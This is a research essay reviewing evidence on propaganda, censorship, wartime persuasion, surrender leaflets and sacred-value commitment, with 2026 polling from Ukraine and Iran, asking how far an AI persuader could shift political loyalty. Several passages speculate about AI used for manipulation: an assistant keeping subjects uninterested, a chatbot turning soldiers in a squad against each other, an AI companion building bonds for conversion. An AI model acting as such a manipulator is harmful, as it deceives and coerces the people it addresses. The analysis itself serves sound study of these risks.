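Propaganda can be useful even when nobody believes it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that a government shows it has the resources to keep order by filling schools and airwaves with tedious slogans. He found that Chinese students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to join in dissent. Students who receive more political education may differ in other ways, but Huang's later survey experiments in *The Pathology of Hard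 Propaganda* (2018) support the same conclusion. In those experiments, crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but still made them less willing to protest.

If Huang is right, greater eloquence adds little to this kind of propaganda. A clumsy slogan that everyone has to repeat may be better evidence of the state's power than a good argument. AI-generated text might be a weaker signal of that power, since any small group could easily produce as much of it.

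### Is the support real?

A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers show half of a sample a list of three politicians and ask each person how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the ruler's name added. If the averages are 1.2 and 2.0, the difference implies that about 80 per cent of people support the ruler.

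In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments conducted in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin. Their estimate was about 80 per cent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly, which suggested that most of his declared supporters were not lying. When the researchers repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the lists implied that he was 10 to 20 points less popular than ordinary polls suggested. But people tend to undercount when a list is longer, and tests with harmless items indicated that this error could account for much of the gap, so the true level of his support was much less certain than in 2015.

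A list experiment can detect lying, but it doesn't show why people sincerely approve. If someone supports a president because television has hidden his failures, the experiment counts that person as a genuine supporter. The support is sincere, but it depends on the failures staying hidden.

### Uncensored news that few people read

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested whether such support would collapse as soon as people could read uncensored news. Their experiment involved nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free software for getting around China's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the software did not use it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

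Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a limited period, for example by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They became more knowledgeable about events the government censored, more pessimistic about the economy and less trusting of the government. The software that blocked the sites and low demand for uncensored news had both been protecting the government. Demand was low because students who had never read such news did not know how much they would value it.

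An older example comes from East Germany, where most of the country could receive West German television but the area around Dresden could not. In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with life under communism, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment. Danning cites later research by Crabtree and colleagues (2015) that found no connection between the broadcasts and the protests of 1989.

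These results suggest that a ruler with an AI assistant would find it easier to keep people uninterested than to argue with them. They also suggest that a rival's assistant could arouse people's interest, as Chen and Yang's quizzes did, by mentioning censored events while answering an ordinary question.

### Rulers who depend on seeming competent

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators have relied less on terror than Stalin or Mao did, and more on convincing the public that they govern well. In this account, ordinary citizens cannot observe a ruler's competence directly, so they infer it from their own standard of living and the news. A small, better-informed elite knows the truth, so the ruler has to buy its silence or censor it. Open violence is a last resort because it suggests that something has gone wrong. Guriev and Treisman found that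 dictators who took power in recent decades carried out fewer political killings than earlier ones, and that their speeches focused on economic performance and public services, much as democratic leaders' speeches do.

Peru under Alberto Fujimori shows how much such a ruler depends on controlling the news. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of the bribes he paid, and the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) analyzed these records in *How to Subvert Democracy*. A television channel's owner typically received a bribe about a hundred times as large as a politician's. In September 2000, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a member of congress, and Fujimori's government fell within months.

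A superhuman persuader would be most useful to a ruler of this type, whose support depends on beliefs about facts that most people cannot check. But in Guriev and Treisman's model, a deep enough economic crisis reveals the ruler's incompetence regardless of what the news reports.

### Approval, resignation and fear

People may obey a ruler because they approve of him, see no alternative, or are afraid. Approval can amount to consent, but resignation and fear produce only acquiescence, which means obeying without accepting that the ruler is entitled to obedience. All three can look the same in stable times, but the differences tend to show after a visible failure, such as a lost war or a collapsing currency. No experiment has compared how well each lasts after such a failure, but historical cases suggest an answer.

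Approval based on competence is the most vulnerable to failure, since failure is direct evidence against it. On 30 March 1982, Argentines demonstrated against their military government. Three days later the government seized the Falkland Islands, and crowds cheered. Britain retook the islands in June, and President Leopoldo Galtieri, a general, lost office within days. Approval based on belief in the ruler's right to rule is more durable. Voters who think an elected president has ruined the economy usually still accept his right to finish his term. This is legitimacy in Weber's sense, and propaganda about a ruler's achievements does not produce it.

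Resigned people already expected little, so a failure that only makes them poorer may change nothing. They become dangerous to the ruler when a failure makes an alternative look possible. Frightened people can stay afraid even through a catastrophe, as long as the state can still punish them. North Korea's government outlasted a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of its subjects. But people stop being afraid when enforcement fails. In December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest booed the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a televised speech, and he fled the next day as the army changed sides.

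To win the more durable kind of approval, a persuader would have to change people's standards for who may rule. The best evidence that anyone can do this comes from schooling and long monopoly. School lasts for years, starts before children have opinions of their own, surrounds them with classmates learning the same thing, and makes their careers depend on giving the right answers. A conversation with an AI has none of these advantages, and most of its effect fades within months. An AI tutor in every classroom could have most of these advantages, but its owner would have to wait a decade or more for the pupils to grow up.

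The standards might not protect the ruler even then. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that years after reunification East Germans, especially older ones, still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They estimated the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. Communist rule had apparently given East Germans a lasting belief about what a government owes its people, but that belief did not stop them from bringing down their government in 1989.

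## The wartime record of attempts to break an enemy's will

Armies cannot run their enemy's schools or broadcasters, so they have usually combined propaganda with bombing, hunger and encirclement. This makes it hard to tell how much the propaganda achieved.

### Bombing and civilian morale

Before the Second World War, some air power theorists expected bombed civilians to force their governments to make peace. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) tested this idea using interviews with 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns, captured letters and the Nazi regime's reports on the public mood. Bombing had killed about 305,000 civilians and lowered morale. People in bombed towns were more likely than others to distrust their leaders and be willing to surrender. They tended to blame the Nazis for failing to stop the raids, so the bombing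 did not stiffen their resistance.

By the start of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but Germany fought on for another sixteen months. The summary volumes of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), written just after the war and later reprinted, concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. Instead, most kept going to work. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Low morale seriously threatened the war effort only in the last months, when Germany was already losing territory.

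Heavy bombing did not lower morale much more than light bombing did. Morale differed most between towns the Allies had not bombed and towns they had bombed lightly. In the worst-hit places, people became apathetic, which made them easier for the regime to control, and many of the most discouraged had left.

The interviews took place in June and July 1945, under Allied occupation, when Germans had good reason to say they had lost faith in Hitler early. But the regime's wartime reports also recorded falling morale.

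The Japanese government hid its defeats until it lost the island of Saipan in July 1944, a loss it could not conceal. Postwar interviews produced these estimates of how doubt then spread.

| Date | Situation | Thought Japan would lose or could not win |
|---|---|---|
| June 1944 | Before the loss of Saipan | 2% |
| December 1944 | Air raids on Japan, defeats in the Philippines | 10% |
| March 1945 | Start of night fire-bombing, smaller food ration | 19% |
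| June 1945 | After the American landings on Okinawa | 46% |
| August 1945 | Just before the surrender | 68% |

By the end of the war, 64 per cent of Japanese felt personally unable to go on with it. Even so, the police and a tradition of obedience kept people obeying, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that most would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered it.

A small ruling group made Japan's decision to surrender, and public opinion was only one of its considerations. By February 1944 Rear Admiral Takagi of the Navy General Staff had studied ship and aircraft losses and concluded that Japan could not win. Leaders who agreed with him spent the next year and a half telling their colleagues how the war was really going and replacing two prime ministers. Even after Hiroshima and the Soviet Union's entry into the war, the six members of the Supreme War Direction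 Council were evenly divided over the terms, and the Emperor had to decide. This is some evidence that persuading a few well-placed people can help to end a war. But the persuaders were insiders, their message was true, and each new defeat confirmed it.

The German study ends with a claim that anticipates hopes for AI. It argues that the effect on morale could have been much greater, "perhaps even crucial", if the Allies had measured morale during the war and used the results to direct both bombing and propaganda. Better targeting might well have made more Germans despair, but most already expected to lose, and it was mainly the police who held them back, along with habits of obedience and fear of what defeat would bring.

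### Why punishing civilians rarely makes governments concede

The political scientist Robert Pape expressed a government's decision to keep fighting as a simple sum:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of continued resistance. B is the benefit of holding out successfully, such as keeping a province, and p(B) is the chance of getting it. C is the loss that resisting could bring, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The government should concede when R falls below zero.

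Suppose a province is worth 100 to a government, which thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping it and is certain to suffer costs of 30. R is then 60 − 30, or 30. If bombing raises the costs to 50, R falls to 10 and the government fights on. If the attacker instead destroys enough of the government's army to cut its chance of success to 20 per cent, R falls to −10, even though costs are still 30. Pape calls the first strategy punishment and the second denial.

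*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) examines more than thirty air campaigns and concludes that attackers succeed by defeating the enemy's military strategy, not by attacking its economy, people or leaders. Governments value their own territory so highly that conventional bombing rarely inflicts enough suffering to make them give it up. They can also limit the suffering by evacuating cities and rationing food. The civilians who suffer most have little say in whether to concede, and are often too busy surviving to rebel.

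Japan is a disputed case. Pape attributed its surrender mainly to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which made defending the home islands look hopeless. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that control of the air could have forced a surrender even without the atomic bombs. An Air University article with the same title as Pape's book, *Bombing to Win*, argues that strategic bombing can be effective and that denial is hard to achieve, especially in the nuclear age.

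A persuader could in principle target any term in the sum. Threats about the cost of fighting resemble punishment and would probably fail for the same reasons. Convincing a government that it cannot win is more promising, but its generals have their own reports from the front. If they are winning, the persuader has to deceive them about something they watch closely. The value of the territory may be the hardest term to change, particularly for people who regard the land as sacred.

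### Surrender leaflets and small units

Soldiers can act on a message more easily than civilians can, because a soldier can leave the war by surrendering or deserting. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had both worked in Allied psychological warfare, used interviews with prisoners to explain why so few German soldiers had deserted. A typical soldier kept fighting as long as his squad or platoon gave him companionship, protection and leaders he respected. Leaflets attacking the Nazi government had little effect on him because politics was not his main reason for fighting. Deserters were often men who had never fitted in with their comrades.

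When a unit broke up, its survivors became much more receptive to Allied propaganda. A man separated from his friends and short of food wanted to know whether the enemy would shoot him if he gave himself up. The most useful leaflets were safe-conduct passes, which promised good treatment and told Allied soldiers to provide it. Political loyalty also changed with the course of the war. Well over half of German prisoners expressed trust in Hitler in January 1945, but about 30 per cent did in March.

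The historian Omer Bartov disputed the emphasis on comradeship in *Hitler's Army* (1991). Casualties on the Eastern Front were so high that small groups seldom stayed together for long, yet the army kept fighting. Bartov gave more weight to Nazi indoctrination and to savage discipline, under which the army executed as many as 15,000 of its own men. Depending on which account is right, enemy propaganda would have to overcome either a soldier's loyalty to his friends or years of indoctrination and the threat of a firing squad.

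An AI that could talk privately with each soldier by phone might try something leaflets could not, such as turning members of a squad against one another. But squad members live together and can compare what the AI has told them.

### Vietnam and Iraq

In 1963 South Vietnam, with American support, began the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which offered amnesty, money and job training to Communists who changed sides. Leaflets, loudspeakers and former comrades spread the offer. By the end of 1971 officials had counted about 194,000 defectors.

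The state of the war seems to have mattered more than the wording of the appeals. About 27,000 people defected in 1967. The number fell to 18,000 in 1968, when the Communists launched the Tet Offensive, and rose to 47,000 in 1969, after they had suffered heavy losses and the government had retaken much of the countryside. Some of that rise may be false, because officials paid rewards to people who brought in defectors. Most defectors were local guerrillas or minor officials, and very few came from the North Vietnamese army. In interviews, defectors mentioned hardship, fear of death and missing their families more often than a change of political belief. The programme took many people from the Communists but did not break their leaders' will, and the Communists won the war in 1975.

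In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces and took about 87,000 prisoners. American researchers later asked prisoners about the three main kinds of message.

| Message | Received it | Believed it | Said it influenced their surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| Radio | 58% | 46% | 34% |
| Loudspeakers | 34% | 18% | 16% |

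Leaflets therefore reached almost everyone, which few election campaigns could match. But the prisoners were answering their captors, and they had been through more than five weeks of bombing, often with little food or water. Some leaflets told a named unit that B-52s would bomb it the next day. After the bombing, more leaflets followed, so soldiers who then surrendered were responding mostly to coercion. A 1992 report for the House Armed Services Committee estimated that about 153,000 Iraqi soldiers had deserted before the ground attack began.

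The leaflets probably still made a difference. A soldier who already wants to surrender may keep fighting because he doesn't know how to give up without being killed by his own side or the enemy. Simple instructions can solve that problem, and writing them doesn't require superhuman persuasive skill.

### Persuading one's own side to fight

Propaganda may strengthen a country's own army more than it weakens the enemy's. Benjamin Barber and Charles Miller (2019), in *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, found that German soldiers from places with better reception of Nazi radio were more likely to win medals for bravery. This comparison depends on the places being otherwise alike. Medals are also an imperfect measure, since officers might have favoured men who sounded like loyal Nazis. But the result suggests that years of hearing their own side's propaganda at home can strengthen soldiers' resolve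 later, which would make them harder for an enemy to persuade.

But a government cannot count on its public to rally behind a war. CISSM's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026), a review of American polls by a University of Maryland research centre, found that President Trump's average approval was 41 per cent just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. It had slipped to 39 per cent by the time a ceasefire was announced on 7 April.

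### A fake order to surrender

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video also spread on social media, but no unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

The fake was crude, with a head that didn't match the body and an unnatural voice. Ukrainian officials had warned the public about two weeks earlier to expect this kind of forgery, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video dismissing it. The episode shows that a poor fake fails against an audience that has been warned and can check. A convincing fake sent privately to a garrison that had lost contact with its headquarters would be much harder to reject.

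### Ukrainian opinion after years of war

Since 2022 Ukrainians have lived with bombardment, Russian propaganda and, more recently, American pressure to settle. Polls show that they have grown wearier but still refuse Russia's main demands. In May 2022, 82 per cent told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) that Ukraine should give up no territory under any circumstances. By December 2024, 51 per cent said so, and 38 per cent would accept some losses. In Gallup's polls, the share who wanted to fight until victory fell further, from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in July 2025, when 69 per cent wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible.

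In the latest KIIS poll, held between 21 November and 2 December 2026, 55 per cent of the 1,026 respondents said they were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary, down from 62 or 63 per cent in October (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*). Most of the fall came from people becoming unsure, a group that grew from between 11 and 13 per cent to 18 per cent. Another 24 per cent would endure the war for half a year at most.

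h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026) reports that the share of people ready to endure the war fell from 76 to 63 per cent in Kyiv but rose from about 47 to 56 per cent in the east.

KIIS also asked about a specific concession, withdrawing from the parts of the eastern Donbas region that Ukraine still holds. Each respondent heard one of three versions of the deal, chosen at random.

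| What Ukraine would get for leaving Donbas | Unacceptable | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| American and European security guarantees, details unspecified | 61% | 33% |
| Guarantees only after withdrawal, with limited American help | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deployed first, with a duty to repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, but the 24-point gap between the second and third versions is too large to be chance. Better terms made many more people willing to give up the land, which suggests that much of the resistance comes from doubt that the deal would protect them. An eloquent message could not remove that doubt unless it also made the promise believable. NV's *80% of Ukrainians doubt current negotiations will bring lasting peace* (2026) shows how little people trust the present talks, and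 the share of doubters is up from 71 per cent in March.

A separate poll by the Rating group in late November found that half of Ukrainians put peace above victory and 40 per cent put victory first, according to UNN's *72% украинцев считают, что территориальные уступки должен решать народ на референдуме* (2026). Half would regard a peace deal signed now as a compromise rather than a victory or a defeat, according to NV's *Half of Ukrainians would view peace deal with Russia as a compromise* (2026), which describes the same poll. Many Ukrainians evidently want the war to end but reject the concessions that ending it would require.

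Pressure has not had a consistent effect on resolve. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, reports that readiness to endure rose to 62 per cent in October, while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities and Washington was easing sanctions on Russia and cutting intelligence support. Readiness had fallen by early December, after more attacks and the first power cuts of winter. These polls cannot separate the effect of Russian propaganda from that of the war, and they leave out people in occupied territory and those who have gone abroad, whose views may differ.

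### Iran in 2026

Iran's government badly lacked legitimacy when the war of 2026 began, and it had killed large numbers of protesters that January. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed the supreme leader. Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) reports that by the end of November the main security institutions were still working, the leadership had not split, and there had been no nationwide uprising.

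That outcome does not prove that Iranians rallied to their rulers. People under bombardment look for shelter and take care of their relatives, and Iranians had just seen what happened to protesters. Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argued in *Foreign Affairs* that anger at the United States had led many Iranians to put their domestic quarrels aside. But Journal21 points out that their evidence was mostly conversations, and that they did not say how many people they had spoken to or how they had chosen them. It also cites research by TaeJun Seo and Yusaku Horiuchi (2024) on 46 international conflicts, in which support for the government fell on average.

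Surveys of Iranians disagree sharply. *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports a June 2026 online survey of 31,450 people inside Iran.

- 42 per cent called the attack military aggression against Iran, and about 40 per cent saw it as a form of humanitarian intervention.
- 60 per cent were glad that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic.
- 13 per cent chose an Islamic Republic as their preferred system of government, about 7 points fewer than a year earlier.

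An earlier telephone survey gives a much more favourable picture of the regime. For *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) interviewed 1,000 Iranians a few months after the shorter war of June 2025. Nine in ten thought Iran's missile attacks on Israel had succeeded, and about half trusted the authorities. But seven in ten said the economy was bad, and three in five blamed mismanagement and corruption more than sanctions.

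The two surveys are about different wars, and the January killings came between them. The telephone survey may overstate support for the government because people may be afraid to criticise it to a stranger, although Gallagher and colleagues found only slightly less trust when they asked about it indirectly. The online survey may understate support because it recruited people through tools for evading censorship, whose users are probably more hostile to the regime than other Iranians. Weighting by age or education cannot fully correct for that. *Up to one-fifth of Iranians still support hardline rulers despite war* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) gives an estimate close to the online results. No source establishes the exact level of support, but the government probably survived without the acceptance of most Iranians.

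The war changed fewer minds than one might expect. In Maleki's survey, 8 per cent said they had switched from supporting foreign military intervention to opposing it, and 4 per cent said they had switched the other way. Support therefore fell from about 46 to 42 per cent, if people remembered their earlier views correctly. Some who had hoped the war would free them were bitter. Najibullah's *As Cease-Fire Brings Uneasy Calm, Iranians Wonder What Comes Next* describes people asking what their sacrifices had been for.

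The government's resolve also outlasted the first ceasefire. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that renewed strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026), they thought Tehran was determined to continue the war, partly because it believed it now understood the limits of American pressure.

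Iran also shows how hard it can be for a foreign persuader to reach a population. Its government shut down the internet nationwide during the protests and the war, which cost many people their income but blocked the easiest route for an enemy's chatbot. A regime that survives on force can accept that economic harm, at least for a time. And where people already dislike their rulers, a foreign persuader has little more to gain by making those rulers unpopular.

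### Campaigns against opponents who are already losing

Armies usually drop surrender leaflets where they expect soldiers to surrender, which makes the leaflets look more effective than they are. Suppose that 20 of an enemy's 100 battalions are surrounded and starving, and that half of those will surrender with or without leaflets. The other 80 are well supplied, and none will surrender. If the attacker drops leaflets only on the 20, it will record a surrender rate of 50 per cent with leaflets and zero without, even if nobody reads them.

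The bias can also make propaganda look less effective than it is. A commander might save his best propaganda for a fanatical garrison that has already refused every demand, and its failure there would be poor evidence of how it would work on ordinary soldiers. Leaflets might also actually work better on a losing army, as Shils and Janowitz believed. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar units in similar trouble, only some of which received the message.

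*The Reach of Radio* (2020), by Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes, makes one such comparison, using broadcasts that urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to go home. Hills blocked the signal in some places. Where the messages were easier to hear, more rebels defected and fewer people died in the conflict. Broadcasts evidently can weaken an armed group, even after allowing for the choice of target. But the group had been in decline for years, it had abducted many of its members as children, and the broadcasts offered them a safe way back to their families. That offer would probably appeal less to soldiers defending their own country, whose families are already on their side of the front.

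## Surveys and experiments on nationalist and religious commitment

Rebels abducted as children may be glad of a safe way home, but some fighters would refuse any offer. Argument may not move them either, because it usually involves trying to show people that a different course would serve their aims better, and these fighters do not see their cause as a means to anything else. Much of the research on such people comes from a network of psychologists and anthropologists around Scott Atran, so relatively few independent teams have tested its main ideas.

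### Values that people refuse to sell

A sacred value is a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for material gain. It can be religious, such as holy land, or secular, such as democracy. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such values among Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed participants as absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise.

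Each person then read a hypothetical peace deal. A random third read only the compromise, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. These are examples of the deals:

| Group | Absolutists | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | 46% (on land) | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
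| 535 refugees | Over 80% (on the right of return) | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| 719 students | 54% (on the right of return and Jerusalem) | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

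The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. The deal presented to settlers already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so Israel would gain nothing material if the Palestinians also renounced the right of return.

Material benefits made non-absolutists less hostile to a deal, as an economist would expect, but they made absolutists angrier and increased support for violence against the deal. If absolutists had only been holding out for a better offer, the benefits should have calmed them.

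Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Among students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. For example, if 20 per cent would have reacted that way to the compromise alone, about 11 per cent would have with the concession. The concessions also roughly halved the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. People did not seem any more confident that the deal would work, so the concession itself probably mattered to them.

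The deals were hypothetical, though, and settlers and refugees were predicting how much their own side would support violence, which they could do without intending to take part themselves.

A population with many absolutists may still want a settlement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate parts of a peace agreement, and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. But these are the preferences of whole groups, and an absolutist minority could still fight a deal that most of its side wanted.

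### Iran's nuclear programme

Sacred values can be recent. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, more than half of whom lived in Iran. Of those asked about nuclear energy, 14 per cent said that Iran should not give up its programme however great the benefits, as did 13 per cent of those asked about nuclear weapons. Respondents then considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their programmes.

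Adding $40 billion for Iran, or a threat of more sanctions, made people who held nuclear energy sacred disapprove of the deal more and expect more public anger. Neither addition had a detectable effect on other participants. The researchers found no such effect in the experiment on nuclear weapons, and suggested that Iranians connected energy more closely than weapons with sovereignty and religion. But only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the programme sacred, too few to rule out a similar effect, and a direct comparison of the two experiments did not clearly establish a difference.

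The respondents were mostly young, male and highly educated, so the 14 per cent is not a reliable estimate for all Iranians. Those who held the programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime.

In 2015 Iran's government accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It kept the right to enrich uranium, so it could tell its supporters that it had not given up the principle. A government can evidently bargain over the details of an issue even when some of the public treat it as a sacred value.

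### Devoted actors

Identity fusion is a feeling of being inseparable from a group. To measure it, researchers show people pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a larger one representing the group, with varying overlap, and ask which best fits their relationship with the group. A person counts as fused only if they choose complete overlap. According to the "devoted actor" account, people are most willing to make extreme sacrifices when they are fused with a group and also share a sacred value with it.

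In *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016) tested the model on 260 Moroccans from two cities with neighbourhoods linked to militant jihad. In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), Atran reports that about a third were devoted actors, meaning that they held strict Islamic law sacred and were fused with a family-like group of comrades. Only the devoted actors were more willing than unwilling to make major sacrifices for that law.

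The proportion of devoted actors varies widely between places. Atran puts it at about a fifth of Gazans in January 2025, after 15 months of war, and at 12 per cent of Spaniards when the sacred value was democracy. In Taiwan, 49 per cent of 613 reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion counted as devoted actors for democracy. These figures come from different samples and concern different values, so they are only roughly comparable.

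The best-known evidence comes from *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017), which reports interviews and tests with 56 men who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq. They were Kurdish Peshmerga, Kurds in the Iraqi army and Sunni Arab militiamen. The researchers asked each man whether he would do five things for his sacred values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, and torture women and children. On average, the Peshmerga said they would do 2.6 of the five, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7.

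The fighters also had to choose between a sacred value and a group they were fused with. Fifty-nine per cent chose at least one value over their family, and these men were willing to make more sacrifices than the others. In an online experiment in Spain, more than three-quarters of people chose their family instead.

Captured ISIS fighters and members of the PKK, a secular Kurdish group, had told the researchers that conviction mattered more than weapons and numbers. The researchers therefore asked the 56 fighters to rate the physical and "spiritual" strength of several armed forces. Fighters were willing to make more sacrifices the more their own side seemed to exceed ISIS in spiritual strength, but the difference in physical strength had no reliable association with willingness. These ratings explained only about a fifth of the variation in the men's willingness. Strong commitment may also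 lead a fighter to rate his side's spiritual strength highly.

All 56 men were devoted actors by the researchers' definition, so the study could not compare them with conscripts or men who fought for pay. It also left out deserters.

### Costs and character

Kertzer's explanation of resolve gives more weight to costs. In a supplementary analysis of 317 participants for *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, information about casualties raised the rate at which people gave up on a hypothetical military intervention by about 32 per cent (plausible range 7 to 63 per cent). UC Santa Barbara's notice of a talk by Kertzer also includes self-control and concern for honour among the traits that affect resolve. In this account, some people are more sensitive to the costs of fighting and others to the costs of backing down.

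The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Someone who thinks that surrendering holy land would betray God has a very strong reason not to back down, and may therefore accept almost any losses from fighting. Kertzer's approach can describe that person as an extreme case, but it does not obviously explain why adding money to a deal would make him angrier, since the money should make backing down easier to accept.

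The studies also cover very different people. A participant who gives up on an imaginary intervention loses nothing, while a Kurdish fighter may lose his home if ISIS wins. A country at war contains both kinds of people. Many Ukrainians became willing to leave Donbas when pollsters offered better security guarantees, which suggests that they were weighing costs and benefits. Others rejected even the best terms offered, and some of them may consider the land sacred.

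### Whether people do what they say

People can say they would die for a cause without having to act on it. Gómez and Atran therefore looked for a connection between fighters' stated willingness to make sacrifices and their conduct. Just over half of the 56 fighters had been wounded, and they expressed more willingness than the rest. But whether a fighter is wounded depends partly on luck and on where his commander sends him, and a wound could strengthen his commitment as well as result from it.

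How ISIS fought at Kudilah is stronger evidence that some people mean what they say. About 90 of its fighters faced several hundred opponents, and more than half of the 90 died, including more than a dozen suicide attackers. Experiments with real money also suggest that some refusals are sincere. Atran describes people who were offered money to write anonymously that they did not believe in God and refused, even though they could have burned the paper afterwards.

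The connection is much weaker for whole populations. Before Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, researchers presented settlers there with the government's compensation offer, which increased their stated readiness to resist violently. That August, soldiers and police removed about 8,000 settlers in little more than a week. Some resisted physically, but there was no armed revolt. Ginges and Atran note that sacred causes can spread widely, but usually only a small segment of the population turns to violence.

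Surveys of this kind are therefore probably better at showing which groups contain determined fighters than at predicting what a particular person will do. Even a small determined group can matter a great deal. If one per cent of two million people would fight whatever the consequences, an occupying army that persuaded everyone else would still face 20,000 fighters.

### Conversion through friends

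People do give up deep commitments and take on new ones. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small religious group on the American West Coast that later became famous as the Unification Church. Its missionary from Korea won only five fully committed converts in her first two years. The group expected God to transform the world by 1967 and wanted its members to give it their wages and all their spare time.

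Lofland and Stark identified seven conditions for full conversion. Converts had felt serious, lasting tension, tended to look for religious solutions, and had begun searching for a new faith. They met the group at a turning point, such as a failed business or the end of a degree. They then formed an emotional bond with a member, had few outside ties strong enough to hold them back, and spent a lot of time with other believers.

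People usually bonded with the group before they believed its message. Miss Lee recalled feeling at one with the group in Korea while she still disagreed with its message. A recently married student was drawn to the group in America but left in tears because his wife could not accept it. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

Several people accepted the doctrine for months without doing much about it, and became full members only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them and next door to others. Agreement in a conversation may therefore be only an early step for a persuader who needs people to act.

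Other researchers found that much of this sequence did not apply elsewhere. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied a Buddhist movement in America and found little support for the model as a whole, but concluded that conversion was very unlikely without emotional bonds and intensive contact. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, compared ten case studies. Emotional bonds were important in eight, and close involvement with the group mattered in every case that had evidence on it. Outside ties held people back mainly from joining groups that society looked down on and that demanded a new way of life.

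Greil and Rudy also warn that converts tend to reinterpret their past, so many may remember a crisis as more dramatic than it seemed at the time. People can also join a group without fully believing its teachings. Active members of a UFO cult had persistent doubts, and some Hare Krishna recruits committed themselves before they understood the doctrine.

An AI companion could supply constant contact and perhaps an emotional bond, as some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests. No one knows whether such a bond could replace a community of believers. The persuader would also have to overcome existing ties. A lonely student in a new city may have few, but an enemy soldier lives among comrades, and his family may depend on his side winning.

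### Leaving an extremist group

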